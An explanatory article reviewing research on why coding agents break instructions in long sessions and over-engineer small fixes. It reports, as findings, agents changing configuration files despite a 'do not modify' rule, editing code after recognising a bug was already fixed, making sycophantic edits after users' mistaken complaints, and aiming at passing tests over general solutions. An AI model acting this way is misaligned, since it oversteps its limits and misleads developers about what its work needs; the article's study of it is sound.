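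Session logs can help explain complaints about forgetting. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Frustrated with aggressive context compaction before plan execution*, one user complained that Gemini CLI had "remembered everything" through long design sessions, but that Antigravity, another of Google's coding agents, had not. A second user checked saved Antigravity sessions with Gemini 3.8 Flash and found that Antigravity compacted the context after every 220,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a million-token window, Gemini CLI would wait until about 500,000. Earlier compaction could explain the first user's experience even if the models were no different, but the first user's own logs would be needed to confirm this.

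## Why are instructions that are still in the input not followed?

Suppose the harness never compacted the rehearsal-room session. In turn 40, both the developer's rules are still in the input, among roughly 470,000 other tokens, but the model writes `arrow.now()` anyway. "Instruction-following failure", the most common cause in Tang and colleagues' logs, describes this but doesn't explain it. Controlled experiments come closer to explaining it.

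### How a model uses earlier text

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Before outputting each token, the model scores every token in its input for how relevant it seems. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and blends information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. A large model does this many times for each new token, so one operation may pick out a variable's name while another picks out a rule.

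A token with score *s* gets a weight of e^*s* divided by the sum of the same quantity for every token in the input, so its weight depends on how much other text there is. If "UTC" scores 10 and every other token scores 0, "UTC" gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 other tokens but only 4.5% among 470,000. To keep 69%, "UTC" would need a score about 3.9 higher, the natural logarithm of 47.

These scores are invented, and a real model can score a relevant token much higher. But some evidence suggests that extra attention helps. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that boosting attention to the instruction, by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length, made models follow the instruction more often but also echo its wording. In conversations of several turns, a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well.

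A model can attend to a rule and still not follow it. Its next token also depends on the surrounding code, the latest request and the habits it learned in training, and any of these may favour a token that breaks the rule.

Still, models do much better when the rules are in the input. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), a test in which agents build systems for businesses, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when they received the rules. Withholding the rules lowered their scores by 0.28 on average. Even with the rules, each model fully solved only 11 to 13 of the 20 tasks.

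Researchers have tested several reasons why a model might not follow a rule that is still in its input: the length of the input, the number of rules, the lack of a reminder at the right moment, and tendencies from training that conflict with the rule. More than one of these can apply to the same line of code.

### Length and position

Older studies mostly examined how a passage's position in the input affects whether models find it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several of these studies and describes the best-known result, that models find a passage more easily at the very beginning or end of the input than in the middle.

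Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of how input length affects performance in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems, put the necessary information at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. They separately asked the models to recite the problem, to check whether the models could still find it.

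Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word when essays were used as filler, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The masked version differed from the short problem only in the distance between the information and the question, so diluted attention can't be the whole explanation.

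The stronger models lost much less on programming. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score on short Python problems fell from 68.3% to 65.2%, and a Gemini model's fell from 86.0% to 84.2%. Claude 3.5 had the largest fall, from 82.2% to about 15% on multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often didn't choose an answer. Claude's published results for programming are identical to its results for adding up numbers, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

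Newer models seem to cope better with long inputs. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of abstract puzzles with unsolved ones. When the input grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. However, Du and colleagues found that much of the decline occurred within the first 7,000 tokens, and a comparison that starts at 99,000 would miss such an early decline.

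A longer window can also improve an agent's work. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on 42 long tasks with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one. The gap was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, although the model could save notes and files outside the window in both setups.

An apparent effect of length may instead come from the number of steps that depend on one another. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the two separately. Each doubling of the number of steps cut an agent's odds of success by about 36% with an ordinary history, by about 33% with a padded one, and by roughly half with a compressed one. Agents with padded histories were less successful to begin with, so the extra text did some harm. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), nine models also did worse on programming tasks with more dependent repairs, even among runs with inputs of similar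 length.

This matters for coding sessions, where length and difficulty usually grow together. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, gave 11 models software projects of five to ten turns, with about 13 constraints to check in each turn. These are the percentages of constraints that some of the models satisfied:

| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 76.1 |
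| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 67.7 | 58.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 49.7 |

All 11 models got worse, but the two strongest declined little after turn 6. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) mentions an illustration from an informal blog in which compliance collapses between turns 5 and 20. Opus 4.6 had no comparable collapse in ten turns. We can't tell from the table whether the number of turns caused the decline, because later turns also involved bigger projects and only the longer tasks had a turn 9 or 10.

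If an agent makes the same mistake just as often after the irrelevant text is removed, the length of the input doesn't explain that mistake. The models Laban and colleagues tested failed with fewer than 20,000 tokens, so this kind of failure doesn't require a long input.

### The number of rules

Kutomanov tried to measure how many rules a model can follow at once. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. Over 2,958 requests, the model could follow 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word needed replacing, the limit was 18 or 19 rules.

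GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and its limit doesn't apply to current coding agents. The rules also differ from those a developer would give. A developer's rule such as "Use UTC" applies to only a few lines in a whole project, but following it takes more judgement than swapping one word for another.

Kutomanov also summarises IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 got steadily worse as the number increased. Most of the errors were omissions.

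Some results sound worse than they are because they count only perfect answers. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost no essay followed all of them, whatever the format of the list. But a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect essay only 0.95^80 of the time, or about 1.6%, even though it would break only four of the 80 rules on average.

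The same arithmetic applies to coding agents. GLM-5.2 satisfied 80.4% of the constraints in MTAC-IFBench. If its failures were independent, it would satisfy all 13 constraints in about 6% of turns. It did so in 12.7%, so its failures clustered somewhat in particular turns.

The measured rate of instruction-following also depends on how the answers are checked. In one 2025 experiment that Kutomanov describes, models received ten instructions at once. The share of answers judged to follow all ten was 21.3% when a program checked them and 65.7% when a model did. Wen and colleagues used scripts to check some constraints and judge agents to check others, and both methods agreed with human checks about 92% of the time.

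Their results also suggest that the type of rule matters as much as the number. Agents were nearly perfect at following rules about file encodings and locations, but did poorly on exact quantities, naming conventions and rules about how to carry out several steps. A naming convention applies every time the agent names something, whereas a rule about where to put a new file applies only once.

The number of constraints only partly explains why models stop following them in long conversations. According to Kutomanov, the 2026 study SEQUOR tested how well models kept to constraints over 50 turns of dialogue. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several.

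### What "constraint decay" means

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, May 2026) gave this kind of problem a name. In the study, agents built the server for a small publishing website from scratch. Every agent received the same description of the server's 19 operations and faced the same tests, which included 291 checks. The study varied only the rules about how to build the server.

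Every task specified a web framework. Some also required a particular arrangement of the code in layers, a particular database, or an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program work with database records as ordinary objects. On a set of 16 tasks, models in the mini-SWE-agent harness passed these percentages of the checks:

| Model | Framework only | Plus layers | Plus PostgreSQL database | Plus ORM |
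|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |

Across the eight stronger combinations of model and harness, the average fall from the first column to the last was 30 points.

"Decay" here means a decline as rules are added, not as turns pass. Each agent received all its rules in one message at the start, then worked for up to 200 or 300 steps, depending on the harness. The experiment compared runs with different rules, not early steps with late ones. Trend Reader's *Why AI Agents Quietly Fall Apart on Backend Code* (2026) wrongly describes an agent that forgets its rules as the session grows longer, and so advises developers to keep sessions short. That advice may be sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

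The agents didn't fail mainly by breaking the rules. Dente and colleagues gave a run zero if it broke a structural rule, but removing this penalty only reduced the average fall from 30 points to 28. GPT-5.2 classified 1.0% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs as rule violations, and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28. About 71% of both models' failures were logic errors, often in code that queried the database, although the agents generally used the database they were told to use.

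The drop in score also depended on the rule. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average and requiring the layered arrangement lowered them by 9.1, while the two ORMs lowered them by 1.5 and 0.6, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 regained 21 points when the ORM was added. The researchers suggest that the extra rule made the intended approach clearer for this model.

This counts against a simple limit on the number of rules a model can follow. A better explanation is that some rules make the programming harder. Without the database rule, for example, an agent can choose simpler storage. Kutomanov describes a more extreme case from a 2026 study by Mittal, in which adding a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. So if code breaks after a developer adds a rule, it may be because the model followed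 the rule.

### Knowing a rule and applying it at the right moment

If the developer asked in turn 41, "What did we agree about times?", the model would probably answer correctly, because the question directs its attention to the rule. The request "Record the time when someone cancels a booking" is a much weaker reminder of the rule. Psychologists use the term retrospective memory for recalling something when asked, and prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right moment without a reminder.

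In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on identical conversations. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in a taxi's trunk and, many messages later, writes "I've arrived." A good assistant should mention the cello. In other scenarios, a developer takes a debugging shortcut that would be dangerous in the finished product.

When asked directly, GPT-4o recalled the relevant fact at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Without being asked, it gave a reminder of the fact over 90% of the time when the input held only the relevant messages, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. These results distinguish finding information from using it more clearly than the length experiments do. The fact was equally easy to recall in both cases, but in the long conversation the model usually failed to connect it with the new message.

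Scenarios with explicit rules held up much better, at about 90% with 100,000 tokens. The messages that called for those rules tended to repeat words from them, which probably helped the model connect the two. In the rehearsal-room project, the request to "record the time" shares a word with the UTC rule but none with the ban on new libraries. But Kutomanov reports that prohibitions hardly suffered in Mittal's experiment, where the models had to follow rules about form while doing another task. So it is hard to predict which of the two rules the agent would break first.

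Models also did worse when the critical message contained another request, as a developer's message nearly always does. The table gives the percentage of correct responses in short conversations, averaging 2,500 tokens, and in versions of about 40,000 tokens:

| Model and length | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, short | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
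| GPT-4.1, 40,000 tokens | 51.2 | 23.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning), short | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning), 40,000 tokens | 92.6 | 78.3 | 39.8 |

GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap considerably, but partly by giving reminders too often. It reminded users of the risk in more than half of the cases where they had already dealt with it. A coding agent with the same tendency might apply a rule after the developer had dropped it.

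Most of these scenarios required the model to infer that a casual remark would matter later. A developer's rule is usually more explicit, which helps. When the user added something like "give me a heads-up if I forget", GPT-4.1's score on one group of short tasks rose from 57.4% to 100%. But even with explicit wording, its score on the rule-based tasks at 40,000 tokens fell from 98.5% to 83.5% when there was another request.

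Zhang and colleagues also suggest that hard reasoning leaves a model with less capacity to notice earlier constraints. They gave a Qwen3 model a competition maths problem to solve between the constraint and the moment to apply it. After reasoning of similar length, the model gave the required reminder in 47.1% of the 272 trials where it had solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 where it had not. They call this difference robust, but with so few trials it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

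Coding agents can also fail to use notes stored outside the input. Saha gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 four relevant notes and the tools to read them. The agent made 114 round trips between model and tools but never read the notes. This was a single run, and the agent may not have needed the notes, since it completed the task without them.

### Rules that change over many sessions

*From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models remember programming rules without being reminded, using a dataset called MemoryCode. A mentor talks to a new employee over as many as 100 sessions, mixing office news with rules such as "always start function names with 'g_'". The mentor later changes some of the rules. The model plays the employee. It receives the text of all the sessions at once, at most 63,000 tokens, and is then asked to write a function, with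 no mention of the rules in the request.

GPT-4o followed a rule more than 90% of the time when it received the rule alone. When the input also contained the text of more than 15 sessions, its accuracy fell to 30%, and with 100 sessions every model scored about 10%. These models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

The researchers tested whether the surrounding conversation caused the failures by removing it and giving the model Command R+ only the chain of rules and changes. The model did almost as badly. This counts against both length and timing as the main cause, because the input was now much shorter and contained only rules. The rules that the mentor had changed most often had the lowest scores, which suggests that the models had trouble working out which version still applied.

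MTAC-IFBench found the same difficulty in agents from 2026. On average, the 11 models it tested were worse at following a rule that replaced an old one than at following an entirely new rule. Wen and colleagues suspect that the old rule interferes because it is still in the input. Over the turns, compliance declined less for rules in the project's instruction file than for rules in the developer's messages.

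In SEQUOR, replacing a constraint partway through a conversation brought compliance back to its initial level, but compliance then fell faster than before. A model may follow the replacement at first and later go back to the old version.

The two rules in the rehearsal-room project never changed, so this kind of confusion can't explain the call to `arrow.now()`. It could have if the developer had allowed a date library in turn 10 and banned it again in turn 20.

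### Habits from training

A model trained on millions of programs tends strongly toward the code that usually comes next. Suppose the developer of the rehearsal-room application writes, "Bookings are validated on entry, so don't check them again." The agent then writes a function to calculate a cancellation fee, and the function first checks that the booking exists and ends after it starts. Such checks are common in published code and often good practice, but here they repeat earlier validation and violate the instruction.

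An explicit rule can easily override a model's habit in a short input. When Rakotonirina and colleagues left the rules out, Command R+ happened to comply with them less than 1% of the time. When the input contained only one rule, the larger models complied about 90% of the time or more. But in long histories, GPT-4o did worse on unusual rules, such as putting a digit in every name, than on familiar ones, such as writing a short description of each function. Habits may matter most when something else has already weakened the rule's influence.

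*TreeCoder* (2025) reports that two smaller models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, kept adding explanations to their programs when told to output only code, and almost none of their answers were usable. When the researchers blocked explanations during generation, Mistral-7B produced valid code in more than 30% of cases and DeepSeek-7B in more than 40%. In those cases the models could write acceptable code, but the instruction had not been enough to stop the explanations.

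For larger agents, the evidence is less direct. One of the harder MTAC-IFBench categories for the 11 models includes limits on over-engineering, but it also covers other rules about programming style. Tang and colleagues rarely concluded that a habit had overridden a stated preference, but it is seldom possible to tell from a log whether a model broke a rule out of habit. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a case in which an agent was told "Do NOT modify any existing code" but changed core configuration files, which stopped the system from starting. A habit of fixing whatever blocks the task could explain the change, but so could a misjudgement about whether configuration counts as code.

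A fairer test would give all agents the same task and the same length of input, but tell half of them to validate every booking again and the other half never to do so. Habit would be a good explanation if agents mostly broke the second rule, but a poor one if they broke both equally often. In the first case, repeating the experiment on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would show whether newer models follow that rule more often.

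## Do assistants make simple requests too complicated?

Many complaints about overcomplication concern code that the request didn't need but that no instruction ruled out. For example, an agent might add code to validate a booking again when the developer never mentioned validation. If the developer had ruled out a second check, adding it would also break an instruction.

### A field that should have been empty

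In 2026 a user of the code editor Cursor posted a bug report called *Agent behavior* on the company's forum. One of its examples is a form field that kept showing an old value. The saved record had nothing in that field, but after the form loaded the record, the previous assignment was still on the screen. The cause was a condition that treated an empty string as a missing value. The code may have looked something like this:

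```
if (record.assignee) {
  updateField("assignee", record.assignee);
}
```

In JavaScript an empty string counts as false, so the update never runs and the old name stays. Changing the condition to `record.assignee !== undefined` would fix it. The user estimates that the right fix would take two or three lines, using the same update mechanism as every other field on the form. The agent instead wrote a new helper function of more than 15 lines that changed both the page and the program's stored data, so two pieces of code were then responsible for the same value.

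The helper is an example of over-engineering. Rewriting the whole loading function to correct one condition would have been over-editing, and adding a button for clearing assignments would have been scope overreach. A single patch can contain all three faults, and most measurements don't separate them.

In the same session, the user asked the agent to add an amount to the end of a summary text. The project's rules called for minimal changes, but the agent wrote more than 50 lines of code, including a second loop over items whose totals the program had already calculated. The agent agreed with each complaint and then overcomplicated the next task, so the user concluded that the model knew better but favoured solutions that looked complete. This account comes from one user working on one codebase.

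### One wrong line, 60 new ones

Unnecessary code is hard to measure in real projects because nobody knows the smallest correct fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, solved this by creating the bugs themselves. They put one or two small errors into each of 400 working Python functions, which averaged about ten lines, so the smallest repair was to reverse those errors. That repair never changed more than two lines, and in half the functions it changed only one token.

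Researchers asked 20 models, five times each, to fix a function with an off-by-one error that a one-line change repairs. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Among the models that passed every time, the median patch added between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model, and newer models didn't consistently add fewer.

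To compare models across all the functions, Zhu and colleagues counted the tokens that each repair inserted, deleted or replaced, and divided by the number of tokens in the longer version of the function. They then subtracted the same figure for the smallest repair. If a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, the smallest repair scores 1/100, or 0.01. A model that corrects the token and adds 25 tokens of checks scores 26/125, or about 0.21, so its excess is 0.20. The study's average excess across 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195.

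GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort had an excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. More reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others. Difficulty doesn't explain the long patches, because the excess was largest for wrong slice boundaries (which items to take from a list), the listed error that models repaired most often.

GPT-5.5 then sorted the 530 most excessive repairs from five models into categories. A repair could fall into several:

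| What the repair did | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solved the task again instead of patching it | 63.2% |
| Changed the function's outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features such as plots or reports | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% |

The changed outputs are the most worrying, because other code may depend on the old ones even if no test does.

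A reviewer audited 100 of the most excessive repairs. Among the cases clear enough to judge, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits and the other 17.7% were valid alternative fixes.

Models can write smaller patches when asked. The original request ended with "Fix and complete my function." Adding a clause about keeping as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess in all 50 combinations, to an average of 0.131. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the extra code had not been making the repairs more reliable. The word "complete" may have encouraged additions, and a developer with a bug would more likely write "fix this".

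### Bugs that were already fixed

Sometimes a bug report needs no patch, because someone has already fixed the problem or two people have reported the same one. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from open-source Python projects after applying the official fix for each. The agents could see the project's history, in which the latest change was the fix, and could add tests and comments without penalty. The five models tested still changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

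For two of the models, the researchers varied the instruction that came with the bug report. The table shows how often the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the bug report | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

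Agents might make unnecessary edits because they don't notice that the bug is already fixed, or they might notice and edit anyway. The researchers had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When Sonnet was given only the bug report, it acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in 25.7% of the runs where it made unnecessary edits, so most of those edits came from not noticing.

This changed when Sonnet was told to reproduce the bug. In 79.5% of runs it now acknowledged that the bug was already fixed, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it recognised that there was nothing to fix and changed the code anyway. When the instruction explicitly allowed it to stop, the figures were almost equal, at 81.0% and 80.5%. A manual check found that about one in five labels were wrong, but it's hard to see how labelling errors alone would produce this pattern.

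Gloaguen and colleagues call the problem an action bias, but their follow-up test suggests that the agents were also poor at judging whether existing code was correct. They took 150 bugs and applied a weaker model's faulty patch to each, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Both left this broken code alone more often than they had left correct code alone in the earlier test. The bugs in the follow-up were different and probably harder, since the weaker model had failed on them, but a general preference for editing would not lead agents to leave broken code unchanged so often.

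Permission to stop made this worse. Inaction on the half-fixed bugs rose to 81.3% for Sonnet and 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini.

### What builds up over many changes

One unnecessary helper does little harm. In *LLMs and almost good code*, a programmer rewrote part of a model's change by hand and cut 15 lines, about 8% of the change. The programmer considered the original needlessly complex but not bad. If every change were 8% too long, the whole program would be about 8% too long, which most teams could tolerate. The damage would be greater if each change copied or worked around the excess code in earlier ones.

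*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code gets worse in this way. Agents built 36 programs over a total of 196 stages, extending their own code from one stage to the next. One program began as a tool for searching Python files, and later stages added other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. Agents had to choose a design without knowing what would come next. Each stage started without the earlier conversation, so the agent had only the new specification and its existing code.

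One of the two measures the researchers tracked was verbosity, the share of a program's lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code in the program. If a 200-line program has 50 lines that match a pattern and 30 duplicated lines, and 10 of those lines are both, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complex. A function's cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one, and its "mass" is this complexity times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

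Suppose a program has five small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, which makes 80 together. Its `main()` function has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, for a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Erosion is 120/200, or 0.60. The agent now has to add a feature:

- If it puts the feature into `main()`, raising the complexity to 20 and the length to 144 lines, the mass of `main()` becomes 240 and erosion rises to 240/320, or 0.75.
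- If it writes five more small functions like the existing ones, erosion falls to 120/280, or 0.43.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The function first read the user's options with argparse, a standard Python library, but the model later replaced this with a handwritten loop that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options, one for `--X val` and one for `--X=val`. Argparse accepts both forms without extra code.

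Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects:

| Measure | Open-source projects | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 53% | 77% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers wrote the 137 patterns partly from wasteful code they had seen agents produce, so the patterns may miss wasteful habits that are more typical of people. The agents' programs were also new, small command-line tools, in which one large `main()` function can easily make up most of the total. The rise within each agent's run is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing agents with people.

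The agents' code often didn't work either. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed all the tests in only 14.8% of stages.

### Rewriting functions that already exist

Some of this growth comes from duplicated code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five requests, each series on an established Python library. Every request began a new session, but the code from earlier requests stayed in the project. For each request, the researchers checked whether the agents called the same existing functions as a reference solution.

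At the second request, agents reused 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves. By the fifth request they reused only 69.1%, though pass rates hardly changed. They had read nearly all of these functions during the same session, so the code was in their input. In half of the series, the agent had by the fifth request rewritten the logic of at least one function instead of calling it.

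The researchers then varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, learned about its earlier work:

| Information in the request | Reuse of its own functions | Series with a rewritten function by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of existing functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The full source code of earlier work | 29.2% | 94.7% |

The full source contains everything in the list and more, but it did not increase reuse. Perhaps a list makes it obvious which functions are available, while a model that receives the source has to work this out. But only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Adding the same encouragement to the source-code version would separate them.

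A drawback of the list was that the model opened about half as many files with it, and its reuse of the library's own functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause is training that rewards models only for passing tests. Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process makes successful outputs more likely. If success means only that the tests pass, a 60-line fix gets the same reward as a one-line fix.

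Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model. The first was rewarded only for correct repairs, and its excess was 0.189, about the same as the average for the large commercial models. The second was trained with a penalty for length. A failed repair scored −0.2 and a correct one scored 0.1 minus its excess, so a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failure. The second copy's average excess was only 0.050, and its pass rate was also higher, at 78.2% compared with 73.5% for the first.

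The experiment shows that rewarding a model only for passing tests leaves bulky repairs in place, and that adding a penalty removes most of them. It's weaker evidence about where the habit came from. A reward that ignores length doesn't favour long repairs, so the model may have learned them earlier, from published code full of checks and fallbacks. Commercial labs may also use quite different rewards.

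Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training tasks are the cause. Nearly all of them require a change to the code, so models are rarely rewarded for leaving it alone. In *Free Idea*, Kent Beck, who created the Extreme Programming method, proposes training models on changes instead of finished code. He finds agents remarkably bad at working in small, safe steps and quick to abandon those steps when something goes wrong.

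The Cursor user attributed the overcomplication to a preference for answers that look thorough. This fits the defensive checks found in nearly two thirds of the most excessive repairs, and the effect of a single clause about preserving code. Companies use human ratings in training, and a rater might easily prefer whichever of two correct answers looks more careful. But none of these experiments examined what raters prefer.

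Agents may also write unnecessary code because they accept what the developer tells them, including a bug report's implication that there is a bug. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more direct case, in which a simulated user complained about correct code. Depending on the model, agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of these complaints. When the harness had them record, before replying, which claims they had tested, the rate fell to between 23% and 50%, because they could ask for a failing example instead of rewriting the code.

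Telling agents to stand firm worked less well. Given that instruction, one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports on unfinished work. With recorded claims, it attempted a fix for every such report, though there were only 11.

An agent may also write too much because it has seen only part of the project, which was the NYU diarist's explanation for duplicated code. In the reuse study, agents read 83.6% of the relevant library code at the first request and only 35.4% at the fifth, which probably explains some of the duplication there. An agent that sees only part of the code could also add unnecessary checks. Zhu and colleagues' functions stood alone, so a model couldn't know whether other code might pass in missing values. In the rehearsal-room project, by contrast, the agent could open the code that calls a function and see that the booking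 is always valid by that point.

But agents also rewrote functions they had just read, and Sonnet 4.6 edited code after acknowledging that the bug was gone. Missing information can't explain either behavior. Rewards that ignore patch size are compatible with most of these results, including the patches that are too small, since a quick workaround also earns full reward if the tests pass. Such rewards are therefore the most plausible general explanation, though outsiders can't easily test it.

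### What the labs' own guides admit

The "Overeagerness" section of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. To prevent this, the guide includes a sample instruction that tells the model not to write helpers for one-time operations or handle errors that can't happen. The guide also says that Claude can focus on making tests pass at the expense of a more general solution.

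According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Opus 5 may still add steps the developer did not request or use its own judgement about what the task should be. It also checks its work without being told to, so instructions to verify everything that were written for earlier models can cause excessive checking.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra's code as more efficient than its predecessors', but still suggests telling the model to reuse existing logic, skip most new tests and avoid unnecessary helper functions. OpenAI says its sample prompts address behaviour it has seen in the GPT-6.2 models, but it doesn't say how often that behaviour occurs.

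These guides also contain advice that encourages models to do more. The OpenAI prompt that discourages helpers begins with an instruction to be thorough "above all". Another sample prompt calls for a "bias towards action". Anthropic offers an instruction that makes Claude implement changes by default when the user's intent is unclear. Each might be useful in some situations, but in the Zurich experiment, a plain instruction to edit the code made GPT-5.4 mini much more likely to change code that was already correct.

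Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It concluded that it had been constraining the model too much. This suggests that newer models need fewer instructions to write working code. The result is weak evidence about overcomplication unless the evaluations also measured how much unnecessary code the models wrote.

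### Signs of improvement, and patches that are too small

Some evidence suggests that the problem is fading. In Tang and colleagues' logs, the overall rate of faults fell, and scope overreach made up a shrinking share of them. In April 2026, Hacker News readers discussed an earlier version of the over-editing study in the thread *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*. Simon Willison wrote there that he had not seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex "in quite a while", and noted that the study's prompts appeared to be eight months old.

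Old prompts can't fully explain the study's results, since the September version includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. However, the study gave its models only a function and one request, while Claude Code and Codex may already include instructions to keep changes small. Willison's experience also fits the result for Opus 4.7, which had little excess with or without the extra clause. Models from late 2026 may well be better still, but the newest ones in these experiments are from earlier in the year.

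Others in the same discussion had the opposite complaint, that their agents protected existing code too carefully and built awkward workarounds when a small redesign would have been better. The agent in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* similarly looked for the smallest patch that would pass the current tests.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found a similar problem when it examined 12 bugs that had a short official fix but that no agent had solved. The agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 cases they either repaired a symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how far the fix should extend.

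One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some Mac computers, a chart's resolution doubled whenever a program saved the chart and loaded it again. The official fix changed three lines in the code that saves charts. The agent in the published example instead corrected the resolution in the code that displays them, which meant editing four files. Trying to treat the symptom therefore produced a larger patch than fixing the cause. The Cursor helper is arguably another example, because it worked around the faulty condition instead of correcting it.

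### When extra code is justified

A fix sometimes needs more code than the developer expected. A useful rule in Anthropic's sample instruction is to validate data, such as user input or a reply from an outside service, where it enters the system and to trust it after that. For example, if a band types a booking number into the cancellation form, the program should check that the booking exists.

Restructuring can also be worthwhile when the existing design makes the requested change difficult, but it is hard to review when mixed into a bug fix. Beck recommends keeping changes to a program's structure separate from changes to its behaviour. A reviewer can then check that the restructuring left the behaviour unchanged and examine the new behaviour on its own.

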